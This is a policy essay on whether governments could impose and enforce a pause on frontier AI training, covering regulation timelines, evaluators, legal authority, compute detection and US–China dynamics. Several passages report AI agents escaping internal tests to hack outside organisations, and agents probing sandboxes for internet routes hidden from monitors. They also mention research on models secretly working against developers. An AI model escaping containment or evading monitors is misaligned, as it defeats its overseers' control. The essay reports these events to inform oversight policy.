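The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed attacks on three other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent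 Escapes* reports that it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. If OpenAI had begun a six-month pause in July, the pause would end at about the time the Commission plans to open its case.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during internal tests and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. This matters for a pause because a regulator whose powers depend on a product being on sale may be able to do little about training.

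### Late standards

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, depend much more on technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before being told exactly how. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting law entered into force in July 2026, days before the original date, and moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The last duties will take effect more than seven years after the Commission first proposed them. As with medical devices, the EU could postpone the deadline much faster than it could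 produce what companies needed to meet it.

The same law added a ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A ban of this kind needs no test score or accredited laboratory, so governments can introduce it much faster than a general duty to make AI safe. Even so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission's guidelines were still a draft on the day the ban started, with comments open until January. The Commission sent information requests to Apple, Google and Meta that day under an older law about online platforms.

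### Testers who can't say no

Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and appointed its chair that June. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute published its first test results, for five unnamed models, in May 2024, thirteen months after the taskforce was announced.

The American institute, now CAISI, started later and with much less money. The government announced it in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. It reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The two institutes jointly tested a new Claude model before Anthropic released it, but they didn't publish the results until November 2024, four weeks after the release.

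In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. They can test publicly downloadable models without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with China's DeepSeek in 2025, but only after release. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill a year later.

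In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI would get a new director, Chris Fall.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could launch anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the proposal line by line and argues that the tests would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry them out.

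Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs 30 days to examine a model, and the law gives CAISI 45 days. The teams could handle about 24 models a year if companies submitted them at regular intervals. But if five companies each submit a model in the same week, the teams finish two on day 30 and two more on day 60, which is fifteen days too late. Three of the five models could legally go on sale without a finished evaluation.

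Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would help, but it would also give companies a reason to complain about every delay. More staff would help too. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2024 allowance. Khan thinks the main cost would be scarce experts and secure computers for classified work, because running a model for a test is fairly cheap.

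Defining terms may take even longer than hiring. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring important companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which attacks count. Khan expects a similar argument over what counts as a "critical safety incident" in AI. But she thinks the government could introduce transparency reports and whistleblower protections quickly, since it could base them on existing laws and company documents.

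### What the states passed, and what they left out

California's experience shows that a law can pass sooner if it requires less. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of frontier developers from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which doesn't require audits. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These companies can easily afford the fines, but they may care more about the bad publicity.

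Two other California bills were meant to create the missing auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Neither became law in 2025, though AB 1405 passed the lower house.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) predicted on 19 December that it would become law that day. The act requires safety policies and incident reports much like California's, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027, more than a year after the governor approved it.

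Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but only from 2028. The delay is understandable, since AVERI, an institute that works on methods for auditing frontier AI, launched only in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and set out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much confidence an audit would give. Somebody still has to turn those levels into standards and train people to apply them. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government staff could probably do the audits sooner and more independently than a new private industry.

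Legislators can also delay a law after passing it. Colorado adopted a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024 and gave companies until February 2026 to comply. In August 2025 legislators moved the deadline to the end of June 2026 and continued to argue about how to rewrite the law.

The states may still penalize an AI company before the federal government does. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and big companies can make such cases last for years.

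State laws also matter because OpenAI's June proposal would have Congress copy the main requirements of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before CAISI has working tests, the country could lose laws that already function and go years without a usable replacement.

### Washington in late 2026

The federal government has created several new bodies, but none of them has power over training. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages them to use outside auditors. A few days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult groups including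 AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced it after meeting the companies' leaders.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force. It will protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That is different from protecting the public from American AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which already has powers over unfair business practices, has opened an inquiry into the AI labs.

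Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The bill most relevant to a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill's supporters as leading progressives.

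The House version would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system above 10^25 calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A limit on new training runs alone would let companies keep improving existing models through post-training, and this version closes that gap. The department could then inspect models before release and order a dangerous one off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It could also refuse permission to develop a model at all.

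The conditions for ending the pause in this bill concern the regulator, not the science of alignment, so they are much easier to meet than PauseAI's. "Fully staffed" is still a strange choice of words, since most government departments always have vacancies. An administration that disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by hiring slowly, while one that liked them could hire quickly and write weak rules.

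The bills were still in committee in December. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and one of the sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause to top their agenda from the first day. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The Standard reports that one of his executive orders already rules out mandatory licences for new models.

### From the pledge to the office

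The fastest new form of oversight came from AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, the first step in his essay, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block what the researchers publish. It can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

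This took about five weeks and needed no law. Existing relationships saved some of the time. METR had become an independent organisation in 2023, and METR's *Updates* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 and a three-week attempt to defeat the company's monitoring in early 2026. A government starting from nothing would not have had people the company already trusted.

Six researchers is also very few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, as saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that the six will miss a lot. But they can choose where to look, and a company that doesn't know what they will examine next has a reason to be careful everywhere.

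OpenAI took nine weeks and delivered less. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, and narrow categories of information that the company can ask to remove |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, who can't freely interview staff |
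| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second project still under discussion |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such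 assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to interview people not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

Apollo must get OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so, but readers still won't know what the employee said. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva.

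Companies have some legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with free access to a frontier lab would be a very attractive target, so part of the money for evaluators must be spent on security.

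The time inspectors spend on site matters as much as the number of inspectors. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. AI may eventually let small teams inspect large companies, but in 2026 it did not make up for a shortage of people.

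The companies and evaluators also haven't settled who should pay for evaluations. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments and can afford to work independently. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue against this kind of commercial tie. The American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 are a good reason to take their argument seriously.

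### What took months and what took years

The table gives times in months from the trigger. For laws and institutes with no obvious trigger of their own, the months run from the open letter of March 2023.

| Case | Trigger | Mandate | Opening | First binding decision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public chatbots | Draft rules, April 2023 | 3 | Existing agency | 5 (approvals) | No clear date |
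| EU, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | 38 | 34 | None after 67 | Older models exempt until August 2027 |
| UK institute | Open letter | None | 3 (taskforce) | No power to make one | No duty to test every model |
| US institute | Open letter | None | 11 (first director) | No power to make one | No duty to test every model |
| California, SB 53 | Open letter | 30 | Existing offices | No clear date | Continuous |
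| New York, RAISE Act | Open letter | 33 | Due after 45 | Not yet in force | Continuous |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges, September 2026 | None | 1 at Anthropic, 2 at OpenAI | No power to make one | Parts of two companies |

Governments and companies set up testing teams, codes of practice and voluntary access in between five weeks and about a year. These work only with companies that agree to take part. Binding standards, accredited audits and penalties under the new frontier AI laws have taken years or haven't arrived. China's approvals are the exception, and they depended on an agency that already had the power to keep a product off the market.

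Legislators chose some of this delay. The EU gave companies a year after the AI Act entered into force before their duties on general-purpose models began, and the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. New York also gave companies about a year. Legislators could shorten these periods in an emergency, particularly if a pause in training had freed companies' engineers to work on compliance.

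They could not have shortened the work on standards in the same way. Europe's standards bodies had nearly two years to write standards for the high-risk rules, a clear legal instruction and many interested companies, but they were still late. The evaluation gap will probably make standards for frontier models even harder to write.

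## Whether a pause can be imposed and held before a regulator exists

A binding pause needs a law behind it, a way to find out whether companies are still training frontier models, and a penalty for those that are. These are also parts of the regulator that the pause is supposed to give governments time to build. If a government can't order a pause until it has a regulator, the pause will come too late to provide that time.

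The lack of a regulator makes a pause harder to enforce, but stopping an activity requires less knowledge than regulating it. Inspectors enforcing a pause only have to know whether a company is training a model, whereas to license the model they would have to know whether it is safe, which requires tests that don't exist yet. A government with the legal power to order a pause could probably enforce one with a small staff.

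### Who could order a stop

In 2023 John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that no federal or state body in the United States had clear authority to order a moratorium on training large AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists partly to prevent unfair methods of competition, so it would be odd for it to make rivals stop and restart training together. Congress has much broader powers, but he expected companies to immediately challenge any moratorium it enacted. They could argue that the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, also protects training a model on lawfully collected data. Villasenor thought this was a good argument, though no court had tested it.

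A company that challenged the pause in court could benefit without winning if a judge suspended the pause while the case was pending, as happened with the 2010 drilling moratorium.

In June 2026, the government gave the clearest sign since then that it can act quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter under export control law, restricting access by people abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by switching off its most capable models for everyone, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* explains.

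So the government can take a model off the market within days, without a new law or a public comment period. But the letter was about who could use a finished model, and export law gives the department no obvious power over training that stays inside an American company. The department might try to control training indirectly by restricting foreign employees' access to unfinished models, since AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A court might then decide that the department had stretched an old law too far, as the Supreme Court did with the emergency vaccine rule.

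President Trump thinks existing law is enough. In September he said it already bans companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But a pause requires the power to stop a training run before an accident, which is quite different from punishing a company after one.

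Anthropic has drafted a narrow version of that power. The technology blog Tech Trenches describes a leaked bill that the company was showing congressional staff in October. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That might stop one dangerous model, but it couldn't support a general pause, which has to start before anyone can show that a particular disaster is imminent. The law Amodei outlined in November would go further by letting regulators block training when safety hadn't kept up with capability.

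The safest legal basis for a pause would be a short act of Congress, though getting the votes would be the hard part. The act could name the largest AI developers, forbid them to train above a stated level until a stated date, set a daily fine, and make each chief executive certify compliance. The Justice Department could prosecute violations, so the pause would not need a new agency. A list of frontier developers would have about five names. Villasenor objected that there was no easy way to list every company and university that would have to certify, which is true of a broader pause that covers everyone with a lot of chips.

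### A pause with little setup time

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about starting quickly. Its researchers wrote in August 2026 that the US government could already make companies slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the team put together in about a week and presents as tentative.

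The simplest option is a temporary pause in which the government would require AI companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers (inference). Any chips without customers would sit idle. Pretraining, post-training, and using AI models for a company's own research would all be illegal, so nobody would have to decide where pretraining ends and post-training begins, which is one of the hardest problems in designing a pause.

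The team names two main gaps. Companies could stockpile AI-generated training data before the pause, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company might also get a customer to generate training data and send it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' requests.

If penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check compliance. The team would prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company. This is plausible, since Anthropic took only about five weeks to bring in six METR researchers. But METR would need more people, and a company that didn't want to pause would cooperate much less.

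Once auditors were in place, companies could resume some training. For example, they might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for improving their models. The team's other two options are to limit the AI models that companies can use for research, or to cap the level of risk, as estimated by outside assessors. The team thinks the risk cap would be best in the long run, but accepts that it needs more preparation.

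The team's claim that a willing government could start a pause within weeks is more convincing about the practical steps than about the legal authority. The team mentions the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind President Biden's reporting order, as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. That act lets presidents direct industry for national defence, but it is far from certain that a court would let a president use it to make companies stop research. The team also says that some of its proposals, including an agency that can compel audits, may need approval from Congress. The claim may be right, but only if Congress had already acted or the courts accepted a broad reading of the act.

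### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Villasenor thought violations of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. He pointed out that uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and have few uses, while data and computing power are easy to get and have many legal uses.

Whether a pause can be imposed and held before a regulator exists depends on the size of the training run. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. A company that buys that many chips leaves sales records and tax deductions, and it would have to explain for months what the chips were doing.

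The time a training run takes is roughly

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r*),

where *C* is the total number of calculations, *n* is the number of chips and *r* is the useful work each chip does in a day. An H100 chip running at about 40% of its maximum speed does roughly 3.4 × 10^19 calculations a day. The table uses that figure for the first two rows and Fithian's estimate for the third.

| Size of run | With 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
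|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations (the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty) | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 calculations (the limit in the House bill) | 10 months | 3 days |
| A run like Astra's | About 41 years | About 5 months |

A small company couldn't secretly train a model like Astra, and a large one would have to keep up the deception for months. But a large company could exceed the House bill's limit in a long weekend while claiming that its chips were serving customers. A new model of that size would be far behind the frontier, so this might not matter much. The more serious risk is secret post-training of a model already at the frontier, since it takes much less computing power than pretraining. Neither satellite pictures of data centres nor tax records would reveal it. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing or talk to the people using them.

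*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, post-training and inference as separate abilities that a government may need. Limits on new training runs do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so a government would have to control how people use it.

Even large runs could become easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists distributed training as one danger, because developers could split a run among many sites that each look too small to train a frontier model. More efficient methods would also reduce the number of chips needed to break the pause. Neither change is likely to make much difference within six months, so detection is a much bigger problem for a ten-year pause than for a six-month one.

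### Controlling the supply of chips

Governments could also make a pause harder to break by controlling chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's machines have remote kill-switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways "the Pause button is already built".

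Stopping the production of new chips would not affect the chips that companies already own, which are enough to train for six months or much longer. *The Closing Window* finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Supply controls are therefore poorly suited to a short pause, which depends almost entirely on controlling existing chips.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and instead make chips that can only run existing models. These chips would lack some operations that training requires, and could also be limited to models that had passed safety standards. As new chips arrived, governments would phase out the old ones. Three of the researchers explain in Mint that some companies already make chips for a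 single model, but that these sell poorly because models go out of date quickly, a problem that a pause would solve.

The scheme would take time to set up. Fithian told Nautilus that tools for checking that existing chips are not training are "still being developed" and will probably need some time to become reliable. He also said the new chips would take time to produce, so governments would need a plan for the old ones until then. New chips usually take at least a couple of years to design and manufacture in large numbers, so a six-month pause would end well before the first ones arrived. The researchers also accept that countries may not keep to the agreement without a fairly complete count of existing chips, and that a pause could give today's AI companies a monopoly.

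An earlier plan had a similar aim. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, collect eleven ways to limit large training runs and sort them into three groups:

- changes to hardware, such as chips that stop at a set number of calculations or work only with a renewable licence
- tracking, such as a global register of chips and identity checks on the people who buy or rent them
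- legal controls on exports and on the number of chips that factories may produce

They think a pause needs all three groups: one to set the limit on training, one to prevent most violations in advance, and one to look for the rest. They compare this to taxation, where a law defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check afterwards.

They admit that some of these methods, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready to use. A chip register and identity checks could start much sooner because they rely mainly on paperwork, and they would be useful even if no pause ever happened. A government that might want a pause in a year or two should probably begin with those.

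### What the companies' own pauses covered

AI companies don't need legal authority to stop their own training, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so. OpenAI paused twice, each time after a security incident. Anthropic's delay did not follow one.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | 11 days, ending 1 October | At least six weeks |
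| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What went on | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Customer products | Product releases |
| Main work done | More monitoring and better isolation of test environments | Attempts to break out of its own systems, repairs | Security of model weights, alignment |
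| Who ended it | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic will decide |

In September, after restarting its largest run, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company said the costs were great, but Fortune reported outside estimates of only $4 million to $15 million for the computing power used to investigate the break-in. Those estimates don't include the cost of delaying the next model.

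During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside world. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had better safeguards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could hide from its monitors. This is good evidence that a short pause can improve a company's security, which is mostly engineering work under its own control, but much weaker evidence about what governments could do in the same time.

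Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that the pause had ended. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

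Anthropic is moving more than 100 more employees to safety work, having already moved dozens, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that nobody checks the 14-day waits before Anthropic uses new models for research.

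The objection is fair but slightly overstated. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could get the company into legal trouble. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. The six METR researchers inside the company may also be able to see when the run begins. Anthropic could easily settle the matter by asking them to publish the start date and confirm that no other large pretraining run had taken its place.

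None of these pauses shows that a company would keep its word when stopping became expensive. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them in February 2026, according to Axios. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise, but investors clearly didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

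A voluntary pause is still useful while a law is pending. The companies could agree to stop on the same day, admit the same auditors, and announce any restart in advance. The pause would last as long as each company preferred it to racing, and one restart would probably end it. Companies outside the agreement could keep training.

### Washington and Beijing

The most common objection to a pause in one country is that other countries would keep going. Trump makes the same objection, and in September TechRadar quoted him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

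Beijing rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The reaction is not surprising, since Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Some Chinese researchers also suspect a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before it called for a slowdown in June. These responses show distrust of American companies, but they don't rule out an agreement between governments.

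The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could pause alone for six months and still have a smaller lead at the end. If China seemed about to take the lead sooner, the government could end the pause early. An American pause would also give companies time to improve their security, since a lead is of little use if China can steal the models.

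Rivalry is therefore a good reason to keep an American pause short, though not a decisive reason to reject one. But the estimate is rough, and a president who thinks losing the lead would be a catastrophe may not want to rely on it.

A joint pause by two countries could last much longer than a domestic one, but it would be harder to start. Each government would need proof that the other had stopped, and neither would rely on the other's whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparation, both countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. That would hurt customers far more than a domestic pause, in which they could keep using existing models.

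### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to examine whether two states racing to build superintelligence could both want to stop. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, each state can race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states.

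The answer depends mainly on *C*, which is how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the other state is pausing, a state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing helps, and equals (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

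Suppose the states are equally strong (*q* is 0.5), the winner takes everything, and the uncertainty is 0.1. If *C* is below 1.6, meaning both states think a loss of control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, both race. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival doesn't. Between those figures, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Inspections are most valuable in this middle range, because a state that wants to pause needs to know that its rival has stopped too.

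If one state is ahead, the other is harder to persuade to pause. For example, a leader with a 73% chance of winning would join a mutual pause if *C* were only 0.4, while the state behind would need *C* to be about 2.8. This suggests that the United States has more reason to pause than China does, at least while it keeps its lead.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. In a real moratorium neither would get one, at least for some time, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than it is. It also treats the race as a single decision. The paper on the hardwired pause points out that states would choose repeatedly, and that a state tempted to cheat would have to weigh the immediate gain against the collapse of the agreement.

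The condition depends on what leaders believe about the danger, rightly or wrongly. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the government institutes set up since 2023. But by September 2026 Trump was saying that people feared things that "won't happen", and the Chinese government was complaining of fearmongering. If these statements are sincere, both governments' estimates of *C* are too low for a moratorium.

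Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who worked on the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure might rapidly change which options policymakers consider reasonable. Governments would then want a pause before they had the tools to verify one. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, which both governments could do without agreeing that a pause is a good idea.

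## How much delay a pause yields

A six-month pause on training would probably delay dangerous AI models by less than six months. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep developing better methods, and companies could use both as soon as it ended. The length of the delay would depend on what work continued during the pause and how quickly companies could catch up afterwards.

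### Why progress builds up

Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), both worry about this unused progress, or overhang. Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. AI improves because of better hardware and better methods.
2. A pause that governments might really adopt would stop large training runs but not chip production, because chips have many other uses.
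3. So companies would end the pause with more and better chips than they had at the start, and with ideas they hadn't yet tried at full scale.
4. They would use all of this at once, and AI would improve in one large jump.
5. A large jump is more dangerous than several small ones, because developers have less time to find and correct faults.

This implies that a pause delays AI by less than its own length, which is very likely true. It also implies that a pause may do harm by making progress more sudden, but that depends on how big the jump would be.

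Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, which makes AI systems 16 times faster after ten years. At that rate, they would become only about 15% faster in six months. But companies also keep buying more chips. The economist Li Gan cites an estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that growth continued through a six-month pause, a company could resume with twice the computing power it had before.

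Belrose also points out that returns on extra computing power diminish fairly sharply, so doubling it should make the next model noticeably better but not unrecognisable. The fear of a sudden jump is therefore a much stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to a six-month one, unless the next model is good enough at AI research to speed up AI progress.

A fixed end date probably makes the overhang larger. A company that knows it can train again in six months has a strong reason to keep building data centres and preparing data. If training might not resume until a regulator approves it, that investment could go to waste, and some companies would invest less. Supporters of a short pause therefore face a trade-off, because the end date also makes the pause easy to accept.

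### What could slow the catch-up

Companies can't recover all the lost time, because a large training run still takes about three months. Suppose a company would have trained model A in the first three months of the year and model B in the next three. If a pause covers all six months, the company might skip A and train B as soon as the pause ends. B would then be ready three months late instead of six. It would probably also be worse, because the company wouldn't have learned from training A or had A to help with the research.

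Alexander thought in 2023 that a pause would slow research into better methods only very slightly. This is less convincing now that AI models do more of that research, because without new models their help would stop improving.

Governments could also keep some limits after the pause. One reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* makes this point, while accepting that a jump is more likely if all limits disappear when the pause ends. For example, if a company starts the pause with 100,000 chips and ends it with 200,000, the government could let it train on only 100,000 at first and raise the limit to 200,000 over the next six months. The company could use the rest to serve customers.

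Belrose replies that lifting a pause gradually can't fully solve the problem, because the hardware that companies may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the limit eventually catches up with the number of chips that exist. A limit that always stayed six months behind would avoid this, but it would have to remain in force indefinitely, and somebody would have to check that companies complied. She also doubts that politicians would manage a carefully planned phase-out, which is reasonable if the government has not yet built a regulator.

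The remaining option is to extend the pause to chips and research. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research into better methods, and the hardwired pause would change what chip factories make. Both measures make more sense for a pause of many years. Stopping chip factories for six months would hurt hospitals, games companies and climate scientists as well as AI developers, while a limit on training would achieve most of the delay.

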